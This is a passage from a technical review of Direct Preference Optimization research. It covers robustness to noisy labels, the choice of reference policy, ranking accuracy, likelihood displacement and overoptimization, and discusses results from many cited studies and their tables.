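Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, report that flipping 20 per cent of labels lowered their method's performance by only 2.9 per cent. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using UltraFeedback and several safety and mathematics datasets. They compared their method with DPO, SimPO and three token-level methods, but not with conservative or robust DPO.

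TLRS-DPO adds a penalty for tokens in a rejected answer whose probability has risen unusually far above the reference. It cannot distinguish flipped labels from correct ones, so when a label is wrong, the penalty applies to the better answer. Any gain in robustness probably comes from limiting how far the policy moves in general.

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on a different form of noise. They used a reward model, Eurus 7B, to calculate a preference probability $q$ for each pair in UltraFeedback. To create noise at rate $\alpha$, they mixed each $q$ with $1-q$, using the formula given earlier for random flips. They then trained Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3 billion parameters, without giving the methods the value of $\alpha$.

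Mixing at $\alpha = 0.2$ reduces a 90 per cent preference to 74 per cent and a 60 per cent preference to 56 per cent. A method trained directly on these probabilities learns from weaker preferences, but none is reversed. If a single label were sampled for each pair instead, the 90 per cent preference would appear reversed about one time in four. Kim and colleagues conclude that DPO-PRO is more robust than plain DPO and earlier distributionally robust methods. Their mixing test is more relevant to datasets with many votes or graded scores for each pair than to datasets with one label.

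The researchers in all four studies of random noise tested their own methods, and each study used a different mix of models, judges and baselines. The comparisons by Qu and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and Ji and Wan included no policy trained by reinforcement learning, so they cannot show whether RLHF is more robust to the same flipped labels.

### Why these methods can miss a shared bias

PLC-DPO can detect some randomly flipped labels because they contradict what the policy has learned from the other labels. When 20 per cent of labels were flipped, a flipped pair received a higher reversal weight than an unflipped one about 73 per cent of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of weight given to reversal rose from 27 to 47 per cent as the flip rate rose from 5 to 30 per cent.

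These shares are much higher than the flip rates, and some of the excess may come from errors already in the data. But the method also compares each margin with the average rather than with zero, so a pair can count as suspicious even if the policy favours the response labelled as better, but by less than average. Cho and colleagues describe the weights as training signals, not as a reliable record of which labels are wrong.

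Under a shared bias towards length, the labels that look suspicious are those that favour a better but shorter answer. PLC-DPO would tend to reverse these labels, and weighting by $\sigma(m)$ would reduce their influence, so both could strengthen the bias. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the policy and reference model share systematic errors.

The consistency test in PACMR-DPO has the same limitation. Translating the prompt into Chinese and back does not change which answer is longer, so a policy that always prefers the longer answer would pass the test perfectly.

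### Correcting a biased annotator with human labels

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses systematic bias, using a version of DPO adapted to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. People label a small random sample of image pairs, and an AI annotator labels every pair. The annotator can be a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, or the policy itself from earlier in training.

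Training on the AI labels alone would teach the policy the annotator's bias. DeDPO uses the pairs with both kinds of label to estimate and subtract it. If $z$ is the human label, $\hat z$ the AI label and $\ell$ the DPO loss for a given label, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\big[\ell(\hat z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\big[\ell(z) - \ell(\hat z)\big].$$

On average, the two terms containing $\hat z$ cancel and leave the loss for human labels. This holds for any kind of error the AI annotator makes, so developers do not need to know the error rate or which feature causes the bias.

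In the earlier length example, robust DPO raised a biased 60 per cent preference for the longer answer to 62.5 per cent. If the bias came from an AI annotator and people picked the longer answer half the time, DeDPO would subtract the 10-point difference to get 50 per cent.

The small human sample limits how precisely DeDPO can estimate the difference between human and AI choices. If these choices are independent on such pairs, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 points with 1,000 human-labelled pairs and about 10 points with 50. More AI labels would not help, because the comparison depends on human labels.

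Individual pairs can also have an extreme influence. When people label 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, the loss on a pair where the AI annotator disagrees with the person is $10\,\ell(m) - 9\,\ell(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the person's choice. This is the robust DPO loss with an assumed flip rate of 47 per cent. A network able to memorise such pairs could therefore drive their margins towards infinity, even though the objective is right on average.

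Pham and colleagues report that DeDPO matched, and occasionally exceeded, training on a fully human-labelled dataset. They tested it on images, but the algebra applies equally to pairs of texts. They also note that an earlier method used similar corrections for language models but had to generate new data during training.

DeDPO treats human labels as correct, so it cannot remove a bias that people share. In Fisch and colleagues' experiment, the oracle learned its preference for longer summaries from human comparisons. DeDPO with labels from the same people would keep that preference, whether they chose longer summaries for their quality or only for their length.

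## Experiments that change the reference policy

In ordinary DPO, the SFT model is both the starting point for training and the reference model. In theory, the optimum for labelled answers depends on the reference model, through $\delta_{\text{ref}}$, but not on the starting point. The starting point determines how far the policy has to move and the probabilities it assigns to text that no annotator has compared. Experiments can separate the two effects by changing the reference model and keeping the starting point fixed, whereas degrading the SFT stage changes both.

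### How closely to follow the reference

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two SFT models with 7 billion parameters, Zephyr's version of Mistral and Tülu 2, on the 64,000 pairs of UltraFeedback, using each model as its own reference and varying $\beta$. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 prompts with GPT-4's own. The scores below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability, so that $\delta_\pi > 0$.

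| $\beta$ | Mistral: score | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tülu 2: score | Tülu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

The best values of $\beta$ were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 originally used for Zephyr and Tülu 2. Halving the best $\beta$ took Tülu 2 below its starting score, so the margin for error was small. Differences of about a point could be noise, since a win rate of 10 to 16 per cent on 804 prompts has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.3 points.

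Liu and colleagues also found that training lowered the probability of the end-of-answer token more than that of any other token. A smaller $\beta$ lowered it further, so answers generally became longer. The KL penalty applies to whole answers and does not prevent extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens.

### Ranking accuracy and the inherited gap

Both SFT models ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly before DPO. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in many other reference models, and preference training did little to correct it. Four well-known preference-trained models, including Zephyr and Tülu 2, ranked only 40 to 42 per cent of pairs correctly on one validation set. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised this to 53 or 54 per cent, so length explains part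 of the problem. Some of the four models were trained with RLHF and others with DPO, but their scores were nearly the same, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to DPO.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. In the Pythia run, which they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily. But when the validation loss reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because the margins grew on pairs that were already in the right order.

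This happens because the policy inherits the reference model's gap. Since $\delta_\pi = \delta_{\text{ref}} + m/\beta$, the policy ranks a pair correctly only when the margin $m$ exceeds $-\beta\,\delta_{\text{ref}}$. Chen and colleagues state this as a condition on the pair's loss, which must be at most $-\log\sigma(-\beta\,\delta_{\text{ref}})$.

| Reference gap | Loss needed at $\beta = 0.1$ | Loss needed at $\beta = 0.01$ |
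|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.554 | 0.678 |
| −20 | 0.127 | 0.598 |
| −50 | 0.0067 | 0.474 |

Every pair starts at 0.693. At $\beta = 0.01$ a modest fall in loss corrects even a large gap, which is why ranking accuracy rose as Liu and colleagues lowered $\beta$. (Their text describes a positive correlation between $\beta$ and ranking accuracy, but their figures show the opposite.)

The number of pairs that a perfectly trained policy would still rank wrongly depends on how strong the preferences are. Chen and colleagues calculated an ideal ranking accuracy from the shares of annotators who preferred each answer. Without correcting for length, the median across values of $\beta$ was 93 to 99 per cent for the four models. Yang and colleagues estimated that far more pairs, 45.5 per cent, would stay wrong, but they used an average correction $\Delta r/\beta$ of only 0.20 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is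 a reward difference of 0.02, which would mean that annotators chose the better answer 50.5 per cent of the time. Their scores probably come from a reward model with a narrower scale than the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

The reference gaps in Yang and colleagues' data have a standard deviation of 47 nats. If they follow a normal distribution, a more realistic correction of 10 nats would still leave about 37 per cent of pairs in the wrong order.

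Ranking more pairs correctly does not necessarily improve the answers. Mistral's ranking accuracy was highest at $\beta = 0.005$, where its score was the lowest of any DPO run. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but once the weights had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They suggest that fitting the pairs too closely damages abilities acquired in pretraining.

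### A different anchor for the same starting model

If a reference limits the policy, a better one should help. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the two starting models and replacing the reference with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 or Llama 3 70B Instruct, which themselves scored 20.55 and 34.40. The table gives the best score for each combination and the $\beta$ that produced it.

| Starting model | Own SFT model as reference | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 70B |
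|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 (0.01) | 20.25 (1) | 15.37 (0.01) |
| Tülu 2 | 10.46 (0.02) | 7.85 (1) | 11.17 (1) |

The starting models did not change, so these differences come from the reference policy. Mistral gained 4 points with the stronger Mistral model as its reference. With that reference, Tülu 2 did worse than before any preference training, and its output became degenerate at every $\beta$ of 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues propose that a reference must be compatible with the model being trained. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tülu 2 comes from Llama 2, a relative of Llama 3.

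Four combinations are weak evidence for this explanation, and Tülu 2's gain of 0.71 points with Llama 3 is within sampling error. Llama 3 70B was by far the strongest reference, yet it helped Mistral less than Mistral's own SFT model did. Compatibility cannot mean sharing a tokeniser, because Tülu 2 and Llama 3 use different ones.

Much of the benefit of a strong reference may come from copying its ranking, as the results at larger values of $\beta$ suggest. With its own SFT model as reference, a policy trained at $\beta = 10$ would barely move, since a change of 0.22 nats in the gap already gives a margin of 2.2. Yet Mistral scored 18.74 at that setting with the stronger Mistral reference. When the initial policy and the reference differ, the initial margin is $\beta(\delta_{\text{start}} - \delta_{\text{ref}})$ rather than zero. At a large $\beta$, training therefore pushes hard on every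 pair where the policy's gap is smaller than the reference's, until the two gaps are about equal. Copying would also explain why the trained model did not overtake the reference.

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, found much smaller effects. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from five model families. They concluded that which single reference they used mattered little, and that most single references did better than mixtures of all seven. In their view, the reference serves mainly as a check that text is coherent.

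The study used 5,000 training pairs per run and measured length-corrected ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, but did not evaluate generated answers. That measure could miss the damage to Tülu 2, just as ranking accuracy alone would have made Mistral's worst setting look like its best.

### Training twice

A developer without a suitable outside model can make a reference from the policy itself. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) first trains the SFT model with either DPO or SimPO, a variant that uses no reference. It then starts again from the original SFT model and trains on the same pairs, using the model from the first run as the reference. In the repeated rounds discussed earlier, each run instead continues from the last one. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

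| Model | SFT | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 6.1 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 19.0 | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 18.6 | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 31.2 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The second run raised scores in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. Longer training does not explain the gain. On the two Llama models, two passes of ordinary DPO used as much compute as Pre-DPO but scored 11.0 and 35.2, while Pre-DPO scored 12.5 and 39.3. Answers also grew only slightly longer.

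Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to how the second run weights individual pairs. Suppose the first run widened one pair's gap by 20 nats and left another's unchanged. At $\beta = 0.05$, the second run starts with a weight of $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ on the first pair and 0.5 on the second, whereas ordinary DPO starts with equal weights. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that the model learned in the first.

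The identity for the optimal gap implies that, with ample labels, two corrections of $\Delta r/\beta_1$ and $\Delta r/\beta_2$ have the same optimum as one run at $1/(1/\beta_1 + 1/\beta_2)$. For the base Llama model, the best values were 0.005 and 0.05, equivalent to a single run at 0.0045. This optimum is almost the same as that of DPO alone at 0.005, so the gain probably comes from the path training takes to the optimum. However, 0.005 was the lowest $\beta$ tested for DPO, and a lower value might have improved the baseline.

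Another test used two random halves of UltraFeedback and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the first half, DPO scored 11.6, compared with 13.9 when the reference was trained on that half and 12.9 when it was trained on the other. On the second half, the three scores were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8, so the benefit of training the reference is not reliable.

### Updating the reference during training

Developers can also update the reference policy during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) does this with a method called TR-DPO. A soft update repeatedly moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's, while a hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the policy after a fixed number of steps. The updates are meant to counter the flattening of the DPO loss as margins grow, and a hard update resets every margin to 0.

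Liu and colleagues cite the method as evidence that updating the reference can improve DPO. Pan and colleagues point out that it has drawbacks, since it weakens the regularisation and frequent updates make the weights on different pairs more alike. Biases in the labels can also build up over hard updates, as they do over repeated rounds. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), a later paper on models that process images and text, resets the reference after each stage of a curriculum that runs from easy pairs to hard ones.

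### Removing the reference

Deleting $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ from the loss leaves $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\delta_\pi)$, which depends only on the policy's own ranking of the responses. This is equivalent to DPO with a uniform reference. Liu and colleagues tried it on the Mistral model, retuning $\beta$.

| Objective | Score | Ranking accuracy | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
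| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |

The version without a reference ranked more pairs correctly, but its answers scored lower and were twice as long. It worked best at $\beta = 100$, where the gradient from a pair nearly vanishes once the chosen answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. This may be why the policy did not degenerate.

Most reference-free methods therefore add another restraint. SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens and asks for a fixed lead $\gamma$:

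$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

In Pan and colleagues' comparison, SimPO beat DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points on the base models but trailed by 2.5 and 0.5 on the Instruct models. They suggest that the data explain the difference. The base models learned from existing UltraFeedback pairs, whose answers differed in length by 47 per cent on average. The Instruct models learned from their own answers, which differed by 22 to 30 per cent, so there was less length difference for SimPO to correct.

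Pan and colleagues, citing SimPO's developers, say that removing the reference model makes training less robust and increases the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it learned earlier. Comparisons also depend on how well the DPO baseline is tuned. ORPO, which replaces the reference with an extra term for imitating chosen answers, outperformed Zephyr, a model trained using DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.01$, DPO scored 16.25 against ORPO's 14.7.

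*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyPO, which replaces $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, \delta_{\text{ref}})$ and so ignores the reference only on pairs where the reference favours the rejected answer. HyPO is E-CPOC, the untested proposal from Yang and colleagues, without the smoothing and with a required gap of zero. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO on Mistral and Llama 3 models.

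They also tested whether a better reference would make the change unnecessary. A Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO still favoured the rejected answer in about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback's training pairs. Stronger references did so in fewer pairs, but replacing the reference is unlikely to eliminate these cases.

### A benchmark with one capable reference

Yang and colleagues tested their remedy, CPO, which requires an extra margin on each pair, on Llama 3 8B Instruct with UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, with 90 per cent confidence intervals.

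| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.47 | 19.2 | 17.8–20.7 |
| IPO | 20.41 | 26.9 | 25.3–28.5 |
| DPO | 25.09 | 28.9 | 27.2–30.4 |
| SimPO | 25.91 | 30.0 | 27.3–32.3 |
| CPO | 26.57 | 32.6 | 30.7–35.0 |

On Arena-Hard, CPO scores 3.7 points higher than DPO, and their intervals do not overlap. Its lead over SimPO is less certain. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO scores 1.5 points higher than DPO, which is about the standard error of a single score.

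Every run in this comparison started from the same instruction-tuned model, which was also the reference for the methods that need one. It compares the methods only with a capable reference, so it cannot show whether a poor reference makes DPO fail or whether CPO prevents that failure.

Yang and colleagues also test clipping in the appendix. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a version of DPO that raised negative reference gaps to zero, as HyPO does, scored 23.86, and CPO scored 33.97. This is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' results, but clipping may still have improved on plain DPO, because Yang and colleagues do not give a score for plain DPO under that judge.

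### Making the reference worse on purpose

In another appendix, Yang and colleagues varied the quality of the reference. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the pairs, then used the remaining pairs, with their original labels, for preference training. GPT-4.1 was the judge.

| Pairs used to degrade the model | Pairs with a negative reference gap | DPO | CPO |
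|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.23 | 27.60 |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.48 | 27.35 |
| 40% | 60.1% | 15.98 | 24.34 |

CPO's advantage of 8 to 12 points is much larger than in the main benchmark, and it is the most direct evidence that CPO works better than DPO with a degraded model. The researchers also tracked the share of pairs on which the policy had improved on the reference but still ranked the rejected answer higher. They report that this share fell quickly under CPO, while under DPO many pairs remained just short of a correct ranking.

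The experiment does not isolate the effect of the reference model, because the degraded model was also the starting point for training. Fine-tuning on bad answers may have damaged the model's writing in ways that would be hard to undo with any method. The share of pairs used as preference data also fell from 80 to 60 per cent as the degradation increased. A cleaner test would train the intact model with the degraded one as the reference, then train the degraded model with the intact one as the reference.

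The results also do not show how much DPO lost, because Yang and colleagues give no GPT-4.1 score for DPO with the intact reference. Scores from the main benchmark are no substitute, since the change of judge alone raised CPO from 26.57 to 33.97. Yang and colleagues write that DPO's score drops as corruption grows, but it was slightly higher at 40 per cent than at 30. CPO itself scored 6 to 10 points below 33.97 on the degraded models, so "robust" is too strong a description.

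Testing DPO here with a smaller $\beta$ would also help. CPO's extra margin keeps the training signal from each pair strong for longer, and lowering $\beta$ has a similar effect on ranking. In Liu and colleagues' Mistral model, lowering $\beta$ raised ranking accuracy from 49.5 to 70.4 per cent but made the answers worse.

*BA-DPO* gives a small example of a policy inheriting bias from its reference. Its method removes annotators' shared bias relative to the reference, so in principle the policy should keep any bias the reference already has. An 8-billion-parameter reference signed with a woman's name 46.5 per cent of the time, and the corrected policy did so 49 per cent of the time. The corrected policy was therefore closer to an even split than to the reference, and the measured effect of the reference's bias was slight.

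### More or less supervised fine-tuning

A few recent studies vary the SFT stage without deliberately making it worse. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to detect security flaws in code and started preference training from checkpoints with different numbers of SFT epochs. Longer SFT improved DPO considerably, and DPO eventually outperformed ORPO, which was less sensitive to the starting checkpoint.

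ORPO is a useful partial control because it has no reference model. A better SFT model can improve only the starting point for ORPO, while for DPO it also improves the reference. DPO's greater sensitivity to the SFT model is consistent with the reference having a separate effect. But ORPO also includes a supervised term, which could make up for a short SFT stage, so the comparison does not establish this.

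Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, compared SFT alone, DPO alone and SFT followed by DPO on a model the size of GPT-2. The tasks were recognising paraphrases and continuing Shakespearean sonnets. Adding DPO to a strong SFT model gave small gains that varied by task. DPO without any SFT could match a competitive SFT model's accuracy when the preference pairs closely mirrored the supervised task, so a weak starting model does not always make DPO fail.

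Too much SFT can also be harmful. *EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on 100,000 examples for 1 to 32 epochs. Performance on familiar kinds of problem levelled off at around 8 epochs, but performance on unfamiliar ones peaked at 2 to 4 and then declined. Excessive SFT could also limit the gains from later reinforcement learning. The study did not use DPO for that stage, but it suggests that training the SFT model longer to get a better reference model may produce a worse starting point.

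## Experiments on reward growth and its remedies

According to the unanimity proof, the reward margin on a pair whose labels all agree should keep growing as long as training continues. In experiments on language models, researchers have also found that chosen answers can become less likely during training (likelihood displacement) and that the answers a policy generates can get worse. These three changes often occur separately.

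### Margins after one epoch

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on pairs of solutions to maths problems for one epoch with $\beta = 0.1$. In the on-policy version of the data, the larger model wrote eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The other three versions took the chosen solution from the dataset, the rejected one from a weaker Qwen model, or both.

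Yan and colleagues published the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected solutions before and after training. If both solutions are 200 tokens long, multiplying the change in the per-token gap by 200 and by $\beta$ gives a rough reward margin. The table lists this estimate for the 33-billion-parameter model. Each score is the percentage of answers that received full marks from GPT-4, on problems like those used in training (MATH) or on a separate test (SuperCLUE-Math).

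| Chosen from | Rejected from | Chosen, change per token | Rejected, change per token | Estimated margin | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | – | 0 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Policy | Policy | −0.003 | −0.004 | 0.02 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset | Policy | +0.158 | −0.073 | 4.6 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Policy | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 6.3 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 2.7 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

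One epoch on off-policy answers was enough to reach the flat part of the loss, while the on-policy run had hardly moved. At a margin of 4.6, a pair's gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.01. The 13-billion-parameter model shows the same contrast, with a margin of about 0.2 on-policy and 4 to 7 off-policy. These averages don't show differences between pairs. Real solutions also vary in length, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

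Yan and colleagues also trained for a second epoch on the maths data. By then the policy's implicit rewards ranked the chosen solution above the rejected one in every training pair, and the loss was very small. A loss of 0.01 on a pair requires a reward margin of 4.6. This is the situation the proof describes, although no finite run can show unbounded growth.

### Why chosen answers become less likely

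The probability of a chosen answer can collapse even when a model trains on a single prompt. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) asked models whether they agreed with a statement and trained them with DPO to prefer one single-word reply to another. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen word's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
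|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | mainly "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign when the replies that gain probability are as good as the chosen reply, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

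They attribute the reversal to how a language model scores words. The model summarises the text so far in a vector called the hidden state, and the score of each possible next word is the inner product of this vector with a vector for the word. Raising the score of "No" relative to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". This also raises the score of any other word whose vector points in that direction.

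An example shows how this can favour "Yes". Suppose the only dimension is agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden state towards agreement. The next table is for the case where training changes only the hidden state and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Change in hidden state | Reward margin | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
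| 1 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The policy has reversed its answer by the time the margin reaches 0.2, when the loss has only fallen from 0.693 to 0.598. The last row is IPO's target, so a finite target would not have prevented the reversal. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement when they replaced DPO with IPO.

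For longer answers, they derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Pal and colleagues had earlier suggested that the fall was caused by a small edit distance, meaning that few changes would turn one answer into the other, but edit distance did not predict displacement in this test.

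Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, also point to similarity between answers. They prove that a gradient step makes an answer more likely if its win rate in the labels exceeds the win rate predicted by the policy's implicit rewards. An answer that always wins should therefore always become more likely. After one step on a single pair, the chosen answer did become more likely, and so did an answer similar in meaning. But after one step on a full dataset, many chosen answers became less likely. The theorem counts only the effect of an answer's own comparisons, and Kim and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to similar answers in other pairs.

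Yan and colleagues offer a different explanation. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities and find that, as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its gradient explodes while the chosen answer's vanishes. They conclude that DPO degenerates into suppressing rejected answers, whereas reward models avoid this because the gradients for their two scores are balanced. But they take gradients with respect to probabilities for DPO and with respect to scores for reward models. DPO's gradients with respect to its implicit rewards are $-\sigma(-m)$ and $+\sigma(-m)$, the same as a reward model's. They also claim that both answers become less likely as training proceeds, but in their own measurements the chosen solutions became more likely in three of the four versions.

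### When displacement does harm

The chosen answers can be expected to lose some probability during DPO. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these answers first. If the reference model's output then resembles them, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over them is roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the chosen solutions lost probability only in the on-policy run, which had the best MATH score for both model sizes.

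DPO can do severe harm when it raises the probability of answers that developers wanted to prevent. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. For more than 70 per cent of prompts, both replies were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Refusal rates fell similarly on the test prompts.

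These pairs resemble "No" against "Never", since training a model to prefer one refusal over another can make it less likely to refuse. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of non-refusals.

### Quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how a policy trained against an imperfect reward model eventually gets worse by the standard the reward model was meant to represent. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in methods without an explicit reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 to compare the models'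 summaries with those in the dataset.

With all three methods, the win rate rose to a peak and then declined as the KL divergence from the reference grew. The runs that moved furthest from the reference peaked after only a quarter of the data, so quality can decline before training repeats any pair. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, and larger models were more robust.

A formula from the earlier work on RLHF fitted these results well. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it is

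$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a peak without establishing this particular curve.

Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards had a clear relationship to the win rate, so these usual training statistics did not reveal the decline. Response length explained only part of the decline. With a version of DPO that corrects for length, the win rate still peaked and then fell, and it may have fallen faster.

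Similar curves appear with explicit reward models, so a peak is not specific to DPO's loss. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the peak in RLHF to a reward model that may misjudge new text, and the peak in DPO to the problem described earlier, that the preference pairs do not determine the probabilities of other text.

An experiment with a small recurrent network that generates short sequences illustrates this. After supervised training on the preferred sequence, the network was trained on a single preference. With DPO, IPO and SLiC alike, it gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

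### IPO as a brake

IPO did best in the summarisation experiment. At the same $\beta$, it generally ended closer to the reference model than DPO, as Azar and colleagues predicted, and at 6.9 billion parameters its win rate hardly declined. But a larger $\beta$ can also keep DPO closer to the reference model, so comparing policies at the same KL divergence is a stricter test.

SLiC performed much like DPO in this experiment, even though its loss, $\max(0, 1 - m)$, gives no incentive to widen a margin $m$ beyond 1. IPO's loss, here $(m-1)^2$, gives no such incentive either, but it also pulls a margin back when training on other pairs has carried it past the target. This pull may matter more than the lack of an incentive for infinite margins.

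In Yan and colleagues' maths experiment, IPO and DPO scored almost the same. On the 33-billion model, IPO earned full marks on 30.0 per cent of the MATH problems and DPO on 29.9 per cent; on SuperCLUE-Math the scores were 80.5 and 80.2 per cent. Both methods used one epoch of training on the on-policy pairs and a coefficient of 0.1, which set IPO's target at a change of 5 nats in the log-probability gap. By the estimate above, DPO's average gap had moved by only about 0.2 nats. This is so far below the target that the experiment could not test whether IPO prevents excessive margins.

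IPO did worse than DPO on other tasks. Yan and colleagues report that DPO was better at writing Chinese poems with strict rules of form, and suggest that IPO generalises less well because it departs from the Bradley-Terry model. IPO scored 4.7 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. It also did worse than plain DPO throughout Qu and colleagues' one-epoch experiments with flipped labels.

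Together, the comparisons suggest that IPO does better than DPO when DPO moves the policy too far from the reference model, and worse otherwise. A low $\beta$, a small model and preference pairs not sampled from the policy all make excessive movement more likely, even within one epoch. None of these studies compares the two methods over many epochs on a large model, where the theoretical difference should be greatest.

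### Likelihood terms and stronger penalties

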